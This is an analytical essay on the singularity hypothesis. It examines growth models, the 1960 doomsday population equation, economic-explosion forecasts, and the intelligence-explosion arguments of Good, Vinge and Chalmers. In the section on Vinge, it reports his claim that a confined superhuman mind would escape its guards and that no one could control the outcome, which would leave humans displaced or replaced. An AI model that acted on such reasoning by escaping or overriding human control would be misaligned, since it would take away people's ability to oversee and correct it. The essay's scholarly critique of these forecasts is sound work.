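# The singularity hypothesis: could cultural evolution driven by machine intelligence supersede human history?

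## What the singularity hypothesis claims, and the terms it uses

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that technological change will keep speeding up, mainly through machine intelligence, until human affairs as people now know them cannot continue. That supposed point is called the technological singularity, and most people who accept the hypothesis expect it within decades. In one version, the singularity is an event in the history of culture. Knowledge and technique have so far passed from person to person, but on this view they will begin to develop in machines, much faster than people can follow, and people will no longer drive history.

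The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is second-hand. It appears in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article for his friend, a mathematician and pioneer of electronic computing who died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence, without saying who chose the word or mentioning machines. Just before it, he reports von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science and turn to other interests. Ulam (1957) had told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter announcing the first draft, that he wrote it "in haste" to meet a deadline. This brief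 recollection is weak support for a forecast, and the later writers who based one on it had to add the role of machines themselves.

### One name, several ideas

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine ways the term is used. They range from rapid growth in general to progress that literally becomes infinite, which few if any people think plausible. The three main ideas are accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, had already distinguished these three ideas and identified a modest claim and a strong claim within each.

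In its modest form, accelerating change is the observation that technology helps to make more technology, so change speeds up. People who expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty will therefore underestimate how much will change. The strong form claims that the change follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict the date when artificial intelligence will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the strong form.

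The intelligence explosion hypothesis, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, starts from the idea that intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can also improve intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. Yudkowsky's strong version requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, a threshold like that of a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were 0.9, a single improvement would set off about nine more before the process died out. If it were 1.1, the process would grow until it met a physical limit.

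The idea of a prediction horizon comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) identified the essential change as the development of "creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans". The strong claim is that nobody can foresee anything about the world after that change, because predicting a superior mind takes an equally good mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this reasoning with the IBM chess computer Deep Blue, arguing that anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it did. The example does not fully support the strong claim, because a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's individual moves can still safely predict who will win.

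Yudkowsky mainly argues that the modest claims support one another while the strong ones conflict. Someone who extends today's curve of computing speed to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which contradicts the event horizon claim. They also assume that the curve will keep its shape once machines do the designing, which contradicts the intelligence explosion claim. So evidence for one idea is not necessarily evidence for another. Fifty years of steadily faster chips are good evidence of accelerating change, but they don't show whether any machine can design its own successor.

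The word also has looser uses. On the eden study website, it also covers a future in which technology enhances people themselves until they become a "posthuman" race. The astrophysicist Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, applies it to any major milestone in cosmic evolution, so many singularities have already occurred in his sense.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) says that any version of the hypothesis must include a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. He criticizes the version in which the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Others have used population, economic output, computing speed or the flow of energy. Whatever the quantity, the claim that its fast growth would lead to a discontinuity needs a separate argument.

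### Outpaced, displaced, replaced

The claim that human history could be superseded covers very different outcomes, and it helps to have separate words for them. Thorstad describes the dark version of the forecast as one in which machines can make humanity "extinct, impotent or irrelevant" at will. Chaisson thinks people may merge with machines, concede to them or learn to live beside them.

People are *outpaced* when they can no longer follow events. The pop charts are a harmless example. In *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, Schneider and Gros (2019) found that the number of albums reaching the top each year rose over three decades from roughly a dozen to about 40. A listener who once knew every number one may well give up keeping track, but people still write the songs and choose what to hear.

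People are *displaced* when they no longer decide. A driver who follows a navigation app still steers the car but does not choose the route. The driver can switch the app off. Displacement on the scale of history would mean that people could not start making the decisions again, or could do so only with consequences they would never accept.

People are *replaced* when they are no longer there. For example, if a family moves out and leaves the timers running, the lights in the empty house still come on at dusk and the heating still starts at six.

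None of these readings automatically follows from another. People who cannot keep up with a process may still be able to stop it, and a slow machine that everyone understands could make decisions in their place. A measurement of speed therefore supports only the claim that people are outpaced. Showing displacement requires evidence about who decides, and showing replacement requires reason to think both that machines could carry on a culture alone and that people would disappear. For each of the eight cases in the following sections, the question is which reading it supports.

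### Culture as something that evolves

Cultural evolution is change over time in the knowledge, techniques and customs that individuals learn from one another rather than inherit genetically. The process is called cumulative culture when each generation builds on what earlier ones passed down, producing things no individual could invent alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the smartphone as an example.

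*What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) reduces the process to four conditions: someone changes a behaviour or a tool, others learn the change, it improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that improvements accumulate. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared this to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson observed that the !Kung San can live in the Kalahari desert and the Inuit on Arctic ice with the same kind of brain, because each people inherits different skills.

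None of the four conditions requires a human being. Homing pigeons meet them in an experiment by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro that Mesoudi and Thornton describe. One bird learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and continued this way for five "generations". The chains of birds ended up with shorter routes than single birds or fixed pairs that had flown the same course as many times. If pigeons can do this, the idea of a culture carried by machines is at least coherent, and whether machines have one is an empirical question.

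In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates change. Young leafcutter ant queens carry off a mouthful of their mother's fungus to start a new colony, and over millions of years the fungus in the nests has become genetically distinct from the wild kind. Such systems accumulate change until they reach a limit, just as a route home can only get so short, but human culture has so far kept accumulating it. In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Thomas Morgan attributes the difference to the way people nest one task inside another. When he makes his sons' breakfast, for example, fetching the pots, measuring, cooking and serving are small procedures within a larger one. Researchers still dispute the explanation. But if Morgan and Feldman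 are right about the difference, machines that only refined one skill from generation to generation would not have a culture able to supersede the human one.

The ratchet can also slip, as it did in Tasmania, where complex tools disappeared. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained the loss with a model in which learners copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies fall short, and a few turn out better by luck. In a small population, the lucky copies are too rare to make up for the bad ones. The number of learners and the accuracy of copying therefore help determine the pace of cultural evolution, which is one reason the argument involves machines. Sandberg concludes from a range of growth models that extremely rapid growth would be likely if minds became copyable.

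Even between people, learned traits can spread faster than genes. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, gives two reasons. A person can alter a tool on purpose and teach the altered version, while mutations are random. A technique can also spread from one teacher to a whole village, or between friends of the same age, "much like an epidemic disease", while genes pass only from parent to child, once a generation.

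Perreault then tested whether culture changes faster than biology. He compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. Over one year, a typical animal trait changed by a little over 1.4% and a typical artefact by 2.2%. Over 1,000 years, the figures were about 6% and 42%. These are averages, and the two ranges overlap. Japanese smiths, for example, made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while Galápagos finches change measurably from one year to the next. Perreault also admits that we can learn little about laws or customs from the artefacts.

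Measured rates of cultural change depend on the length of the interval. A style of pot that grows thicker for ten years and thinner for the next ten shows change over one decade but no net change over two. Archaeologists tend to measure recent change over shorter intervals, which makes it look faster, and Perreault finds that this explains at least part of the apparent speed-up in the record. In the model behind *Game-Changing Innovations*, inventions alter the conditions for later inventions, and culture can jump abruptly with no change in human biology. But a gradual change that left few traces can also look like a jump.

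### Four kinds of growth

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 100 years reaches 2 after one century, 4 after two and 1,024 after ten. It never reaches infinity in a finite time.

If the first doubling takes 100 years and each later one takes half as long as the last, the quantity reaches 2 in year 100, 4 in year 150 and 8 in year 175. The intervals never add up to more than 200 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Almost all the growth comes at the end. After ten doublings, the quantity is 1,024 and 71 days remain before year 200. After twenty, it has passed a million and about 100 minutes remain.

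The steady case is exponential growth, in which the increase is proportional to the amount W already present:

dW/dt = rW, with the solution W(t) = W₀e^(rt)

W₀ is the starting amount and r the growth rate. The doubling time is 0.693/r, whatever the size of W. In the other case, hyperbolic growth, the increase is proportional to W squared:

dW/dt = kW², with the solution W(t) = W₀/(1 − kW₀t)

The extra factor of W means that each unit grows faster the more units there are, as would happen if each new technique made all inventors more productive. W becomes infinite when 1/W reaches zero, which happens on a definite date because 1/W falls at the constant rate k. In the example, W₀ is 1 and k is 1/200, so the date is year 200.

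In both equations, W grows at a rate proportional to some power of W. Sandberg notes that a power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, while any higher power makes W reach infinity at a finite date. That date depends heavily on the power. If W starts at 1 and initially grows by 0.5% a year, as in the example, it reaches infinity in year 200 with a power of 2 and in year 2000 with a power of 1.1. Historical data are usually too rough to show which power is right.

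Double-exponential growth lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and people often confuse it with hyperbolic growth because its doubling time also gets shorter. Its growth rate grows exponentially, so a quantity might double once in the first century, twice in the second and four times in the third. After ten centuries it would have doubled 1,023 times, and if it started at 1, it would have 308 digits. It would stay finite at every later date because its doubling time depends on the date rather than on the size of the quantity.

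Then there is the S-curve, or logistic growth, which has a ceiling K:

dW/dt = rW(1 − W/K)

While W is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 and the early doubling time is 100 years. After 500 years the S-curve has reached 31 and the pure exponential 32, a difference too small to detect in historical evidence. After 1,000 years they have reached 506 and 1,024. Sandberg points out that growth in anything material must slow down eventually, since even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light reaches a volume of space that grows only with the cube of time. The ceiling on knowledge is less obvious, though there may be only so many useful facts to find.

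How much a forecaster has to prove depends on the growth curve they assume. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing exponentially at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, which is too slow to call an explosion. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence increases a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18.

No real quantity becomes infinite. A formula that reaches infinity on some date has failed by then, usually well before, because something it leaves out has begun to matter. For example, if a post office has one clerk who can serve 30 customers an hour, and customers arrive at random, the average wait given by the textbook formula climbs steeply as arrivals approach 30 an hour and is infinite at 30. In practice, the queue grows until people go home or the office shuts, which the formula doesn't take into account.

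Some economists have avoided equations with a power above 1 because they imply infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. Sandberg objects that a model may describe growth well for a long time and then cease to apply. He seems right, since nobody discards the queueing formula because it breaks down at 30. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, go further and hold that such infinities "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition". That is fair only if a quiet levelling-off counts as a transition, because the mathematics alone cannot show whether growth will level off quietly or end in upheaval. The same caution applies to the 1960 population equation, which reaches infinity in November 2026.

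## The 1960 population equation that pointed to November 2026

The equation appeared in the journal Science on 4 November 1960. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that if the world's population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite in late 2026. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Their argument concerns the accelerating growth of the human population and doesn't involve machines. But they explained the acceleration by arguing that people solve problems better in large numbers, an idea that reappears in later forecasts about the economy and AI.

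### The assumption and the formula

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so each fly leaves fewer surviving offspring as their number rises, and the total follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the reverse for creatures that can communicate. People form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition plays better. The growth rate per person therefore rises with the number of people, N:

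dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k) × N, with the solution N(t) = K/(t₀ − t)^k

Here t₀ is the date at which the formula reaches infinity, and a₀, K and k are constants. If k is 1, the formula gives the hyperbolic growth described in the previous section.

To find the constants, the authors searched the literature for estimates of world population, threw out those that seemed to copy one another, and kept 24, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was:

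N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time that remains before the final date. A doubling that started in 1960 would take 34 years, and one that started in 2016 would take five and a half.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculates that Charlemagne, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper's own forecast extended the record by only 4%, but that percentage counts calendar years, which makes the extrapolation look safer than it was. Measured in doublings, the paper predicted more growth than had been observed. On the fitted curve, the population doubles slightly less than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and slightly more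 than five times between 1958 and the start of 2025.

The title gives an exact day, Friday 13 November. The fitted date falls in the middle of that month, but its margin of error is 5.5 years either way, so the calculation only narrows the date to between 2021 and 2032. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

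The forecast fails even at the latest date in its wide margin of error. With that date, the formula would already give more than 30 billion people, while *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the actual number at around 8.3 billion. The margin allows for scatter in the data but not for the larger risk that the formula itself was wrong.

### How long the formula held

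The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the United Nations estimate for that year, both in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.2 |

Demographers objected almost at once to the formula's exotic prediction and suspicious simplicity, as Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska recount in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025). For three decades, however, the population data supported the formula. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the exchange in Science, from the critical letters of 1961 to his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Even in 1994, about halfway to the final date, the population was ahead of the formula, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November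 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The two curves crossed at about that time, and within a few years the formula was useless.

The growth rate had started falling much earlier. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) dates its peak to 1968, at 2.1% a year, when the formula predicted only 1.7%. This earlier excess growth roughly offset the later shortfall, hiding the slowdown for another quarter of a century. The formula's accurate totals for the 1970s and 1980s were therefore partly luck. By 2020 the formula predicted growth of 14% a year, while the actual rate had fallen to about half its peak.

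### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues never explained in detail how a larger coalition beats nature. The usual explanation now is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food keeps more people alive. Roodman credits the economist Michael Kremer with applying this explanation in 1993 to population figures going back a million years.

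The loop has two links, and either can fail without the other. The first is that people produce ideas, which spread without being used up. If one farmer finds a better way to keep grain dry, every farmer who hears of it can do the same. The second is that ideas increase the population, but only as long as families turn extra food into extra surviving children, as they did for most of history. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, describes the economist Oded Galor's version, in which population growth offset each technical advance, leaving income per head unchanged.

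Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, derives the hyperbola from two equations. If r is the rate of population growth that the current state of knowledge allows, they amount to:

dN/dt = rN and dr/dt = rN/C

The first equation describes ordinary growth at rate r. In the second, knowledge grows in proportion to both existing knowledge and the number of people adding to it. The two right-hand sides differ only by a factor of C, so each additional person raises r by the same amount, 1/C. This means r equals N/C plus a constant. When N is large, the constant hardly matters, so dN/dt ≈ N²/C, which is hyperbolic growth.

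The second equation is more open to challenge, because nobody has shown that knowledge must grow in exact proportion to both quantities. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, the same number of people will add less and less knowledge, and the loop may no longer accelerate.

Roodman, in his study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaced population with the value of everything the world produces, which he considers a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His series begins in 10,000 BCE, when some 4 million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. He also added random shocks to the model, so that simulated histories could include disasters like the Black Death. In one of twenty such histories, output exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it had still not exploded by 5000 CE.

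Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but it did not. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and makes an eventual explosion almost certain. He says the model describes the past well but predicts an impossible future, and he takes this as a sign that human history is unstable and could end in collapse as well as explosion.

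There are reasons to trust the date less than the range suggests. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so for most of the period the output series is little more than the population series multiplied by a constant and does not independently confirm the 1960 curve. The model also underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and has overestimated it since 1990. A simple hyperbolic curve through the same data reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth of about 11% a year from 2019. The economy grew by less than 4% a year between 2000 and 2019.

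### Why population growth slowed

More ideas no longer led to faster population growth. Women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2 (Hart, 2026, *News just in*). The world's population took 48 years to grow from 2 to 4 billion, and another 48 to reach 8 billion in 2022. By then growth was no faster than exponential, and it is still slowing. Two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below 2.1 children per woman, roughly the level that keeps a population constant (Nater, 2026, *Experts*).

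Population growth slowed without food running out. In Galor's account, as Naudé presents it, technology began to change so fast that education became worthwhile, and parents chose to have fewer children and educate them more. Medicine and sanitation had already cut death rates while birth rates were still high, so growth peaked just before it fell. Cohen criticizes von Foerster's 1960 paper for making no allowance for people choosing smaller families.

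Even without that choice, the formula could not have stayed accurate much longer. Hart gives the 1960 birth rate as 32 per thousand people a year. At that rate, the population would have grown by 3.2% a year even if nobody had died, and the formula gives faster growth than that from 1996 onwards.

Physicists have recently re-examined when population growth followed the hyperbola. Yakovenko finds that it did so only from about 1700, after thousands of years of slower growth, and links the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. According to Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues, the population stayed near 200 million for over 500 years during the Roman period, whereas the 1960 formula gives about 95 million for the time of Christ. Both findings undercut the claim that one law had governed population growth for two millennia.

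Yakovenko's hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030, but the data diverge from it after 2000. He therefore replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. This forecast seems little more reliable than the one it replaces. The United Nations count has already passed that peak, though Yakovenko uses slightly lower World Bank figures. Hart cites a projected peak of 10.3 billion towards the end of the century. The steep fall comes from choosing a formula whose descent mirrors its ascent, not from data on births or deaths.

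Other analyses put the turning point earlier. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find that the hyperbola fits from about 1680 to 1966, after which the growth rate steadily declines. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, place the change around 1970 and suggest that better education may have caused it. This conflicts with Yakovenko less than it seems to, because the growth rate began falling in the late 1960s but the total took another generation to depart visibly from the curve.

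Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a brake of this kind. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature, and calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate, to just over two children per family. The world has since come close to both figures. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that it was a tongue-in-cheek warning. On this reading, von Foerster wanted to show that past data are useless for predicting a system that can regulate itself, and to urge people to curb population growth before the planet's limits curbed it for them.

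The paper supports most of this. Its subtitle makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as before, and its remark that our descendants will be "squeezed to death" does not sound entirely serious. It is less clear whether the authors expected the brake to work. They thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to establish, and mentioned heavy taxes on large families as one proposal. They also claimed, with no sign of joking, to predict doomsday to within ten years, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described the equations as "earnest and scholarly". The equation failed as a forecast, but because birth rates fell, its warning about what would happen if nothing changed was never tested.

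### Whether AI could restart the loop

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) finds that output per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. That growth would have had to accelerate for total output to continue towards infinity with a stable population. Davidson explains both the long acceleration and the later steadiness by the same theory of growth, combined with the fall in fertility. Once extra output stopped producing extra people, it also stopped producing inventors in the old proportion. It produced machines such as tractors instead, which could replace farmhands but not inventors.

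A study by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott found that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP, Straus reports in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative lists the study as a 2026 working paper. The finding is good evidence against the fear that fewer births must make a country poorer. It is weaker evidence against the loop, because a country with few children can use ideas from abroad, while the world as a whole has no outside source of ideas.

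The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that the singularity, in this sense, was cancelled around 1960 and that AI could bring it back. In the old loop, wealth paid for more food, the food supported more people, and some of those people became researchers. If AI systems can do research, wealth can buy researchers directly. The systems need not be cleverer than people, as long as a richer world can run more of them and their discoveries make it richer still.

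The argument is right that the old loop lacked a fast way to add researchers. A child takes some twenty years to become one, and no birth rate could have delivered growth of 14% a year, whereas software can be copied as fast as there are computers to run it. But rich countries have already used money to produce more researchers, by sending a larger share of their people to university, and growth per head did not accelerate. Roodman notes that ideas may be getting harder to find, and that improving computer chips at the same pace costs more and more. AI researchers would therefore have to multiply faster than the problems get harder, and their results would have to earn enough to pay for the next batch. If laboratory experiments, chip factories or power stations limited progress, extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting. Economists' models of growth with automated labour describe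 when such limits apply, but neither the population record nor Roodman's series, which ends in 2019, can show whether AI meets the conditions.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues expect, based on the population curve, that AI will meet constraints and avoid a singularity, as the human population did. Their data do not cover the growth of AI, however, and the first constraint on population growth was parents' decisions. The comparable decision in Alexander's loop is how much of the proceeds to spend on more AI research. If the loop restarts, AI could outpace people, but that would not by itself displace them as long as they still make this decision.

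## Good and Vinge: machines that design better machines

Population growth sped up for as long as more people meant more ideas. The statistician I. J. Good described a feedback loop driven by better minds rather than more minds. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

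Good made this argument in two sentences of a long paper that is mostly about how brains store memories and meanings. He was answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build it could have an ultraintelligent one for twice the price, though he gave no calculation to support this guess.

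### The steps, and the one Good left out

In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better than any person at designing machines.
4. People designed the first such machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
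5. The new machine can design a better one in turn, and so on.
6. Machine intelligence therefore grows far beyond the human level.

Good left steps 4 and 5 implicit, and the philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplied them in *The Singularity*. But the conclusion still doesn't follow, because machines could keep improving forever without becoming much more intelligent than people. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, the next 5% more intelligent than the first, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers. If each machine instead gains the full 10%, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the designers.

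The argument for an explosion therefore also has to assume that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

Proportionate gains don't guarantee speed either. If each generation takes a year to build, gains of 10% compound to a hundredfold increase only after nearly half a century. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, all of them fit into two years. Chalmers calls the second process a speed explosion, credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only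 if the time each generation takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His description of the machine was more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network, with many units working in parallel, that would be fluent in ordinary language and learn by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. That is fairly close to a modern language model, except that he suggested connecting the artificial neurons by miniature radio. Being right about the design doesn't make his intelligence explosion more likely, because he argued for the two separately.

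Good was also less certain than later writers about who would be in charge. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. If it were that docile, his argument supports only the claim that machines would outpace people. He began the paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, but a few pages later he acknowledged that it might make the human race redundant.

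### What Vinge added

Vernor Vinge dropped Good's proviso in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He said that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He called the time after its arrival the Posthuman era.

Vinge based his expectation of a sudden change on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests a design through the survival or death of the animals that have it, so every trial must play out in full in the real world. People can run many trials in their heads. For example, they can imagine a branch breaking and decide not to climb it. Vinge estimated that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would be as far removed from people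 as people are from other animals.

The comparison with evolution works only where a simulation can replace the trial. People know enough about branches to imagine one breaking, but nobody can simulate a human body well enough to approve a new drug, so doctors have to give it to patients and wait for the results. Vinge also gave a reason to doubt that speed is enough. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a higher kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. He thought the future would depend on strong superhumanity, but his comparison with evolution is about faster simulation, so it supports only the weak kind.

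Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer could become superhuman, a large network and its users could together become so, people could become closely linked to computers, or biologists could improve the brain. He saw the number of routes as a reason to be confident that superhuman intelligence would arrive. But he also said that the first three all depend on better hardware, so they are not fully independent. He thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building intelligence from scratch.

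Vinge said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. He gave dates because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. If the event was not going to happen, Vinge said, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work, and no machine would ever "wake up".

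Vinge did not think anyone could control the outcome. He argued that a confined superhuman mind would find a way out, like a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards, and that any government that banned the research would ensure that somebody else got there first. He considered human extinction possible, but also imagined human-like minds surviving as components of larger ones. He was forecasting that people will be displaced and may be replaced, and he supported both claims with analogies. His point about competition is a good reason for one country not to stop alone, but a weaker reason to think that rivals could never agree to stop together.

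### Chalmers's version and its defeaters

Chalmers restated the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part is wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
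2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

Together, Chalmers's premises imply that AI++ will arrive within a few centuries. He qualifies each premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. The long intervals make his forecast much more cautious than Good's or Vinge's. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

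He gives two arguments that AI is possible. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method that produced AI can be extended. Chalmers notes that ordinary reproduction can't be, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation alone can't be either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning can be extended by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. Developers have built today's leading systems with machine learning and have kept extending it, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010. The step from AI+ to AI++ repeats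 Good's argument and relies on the proportionality thesis.

A disaster or a shortage of resources could be a defeater, and so could motives. People might decide not to build AI+, or forbid it, and AI+ systems might decline to create successors. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle. But when he discussed the subject at the US Military Academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

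He does not count a lack of ability as a defeater. If he did, his conclusion would just be that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. His conclusion is about what successive systems would be able to do, so a forecast also requires an estimate of what people will choose.

### The case for proportionate gains

Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis he thinks matters most. He suggests that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by more than 10%. His example is Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but designed a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important.

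Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. It is also not obvious that the gap between Turing's design ability and an average person's was small. Thorstad is right on each point, and the example shows at most that the thesis held once.

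Nick Bostrom gives a more detailed argument, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this by supposing that systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant.

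### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, because the easiest discoveries are made first and the rest are harder. For example, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect across several fields. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so higher salaries alone do not count as more research.

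| Field and period | Research effort | Research productivity | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18 times higher | 18 times lower | −6.8% |
| Corn, seed research, 1969–2009 | 23 times higher | 52 times lower | −9.9% |
| Wheat, seed research, 1969–2009 | 6 times higher | 12 times lower | −6.1% |
| Cotton, including crop protection, 1969–2009 | 1.7 times higher | 1.7 times higher | +1.3% |
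| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23 times higher | 41 times lower | −5.1% |

The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year throughout the period. Vinge had named a levelling-off as a sign of failure, but none came in the early 2000s, partly because firms kept adding researchers. The 18-fold figure depends on which research counts. It falls to 8 if Bloom and colleagues include only work closely tied to semiconductors, and rises to 352 if they include only Intel and its rival AMD. The 352 figure is misleading because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

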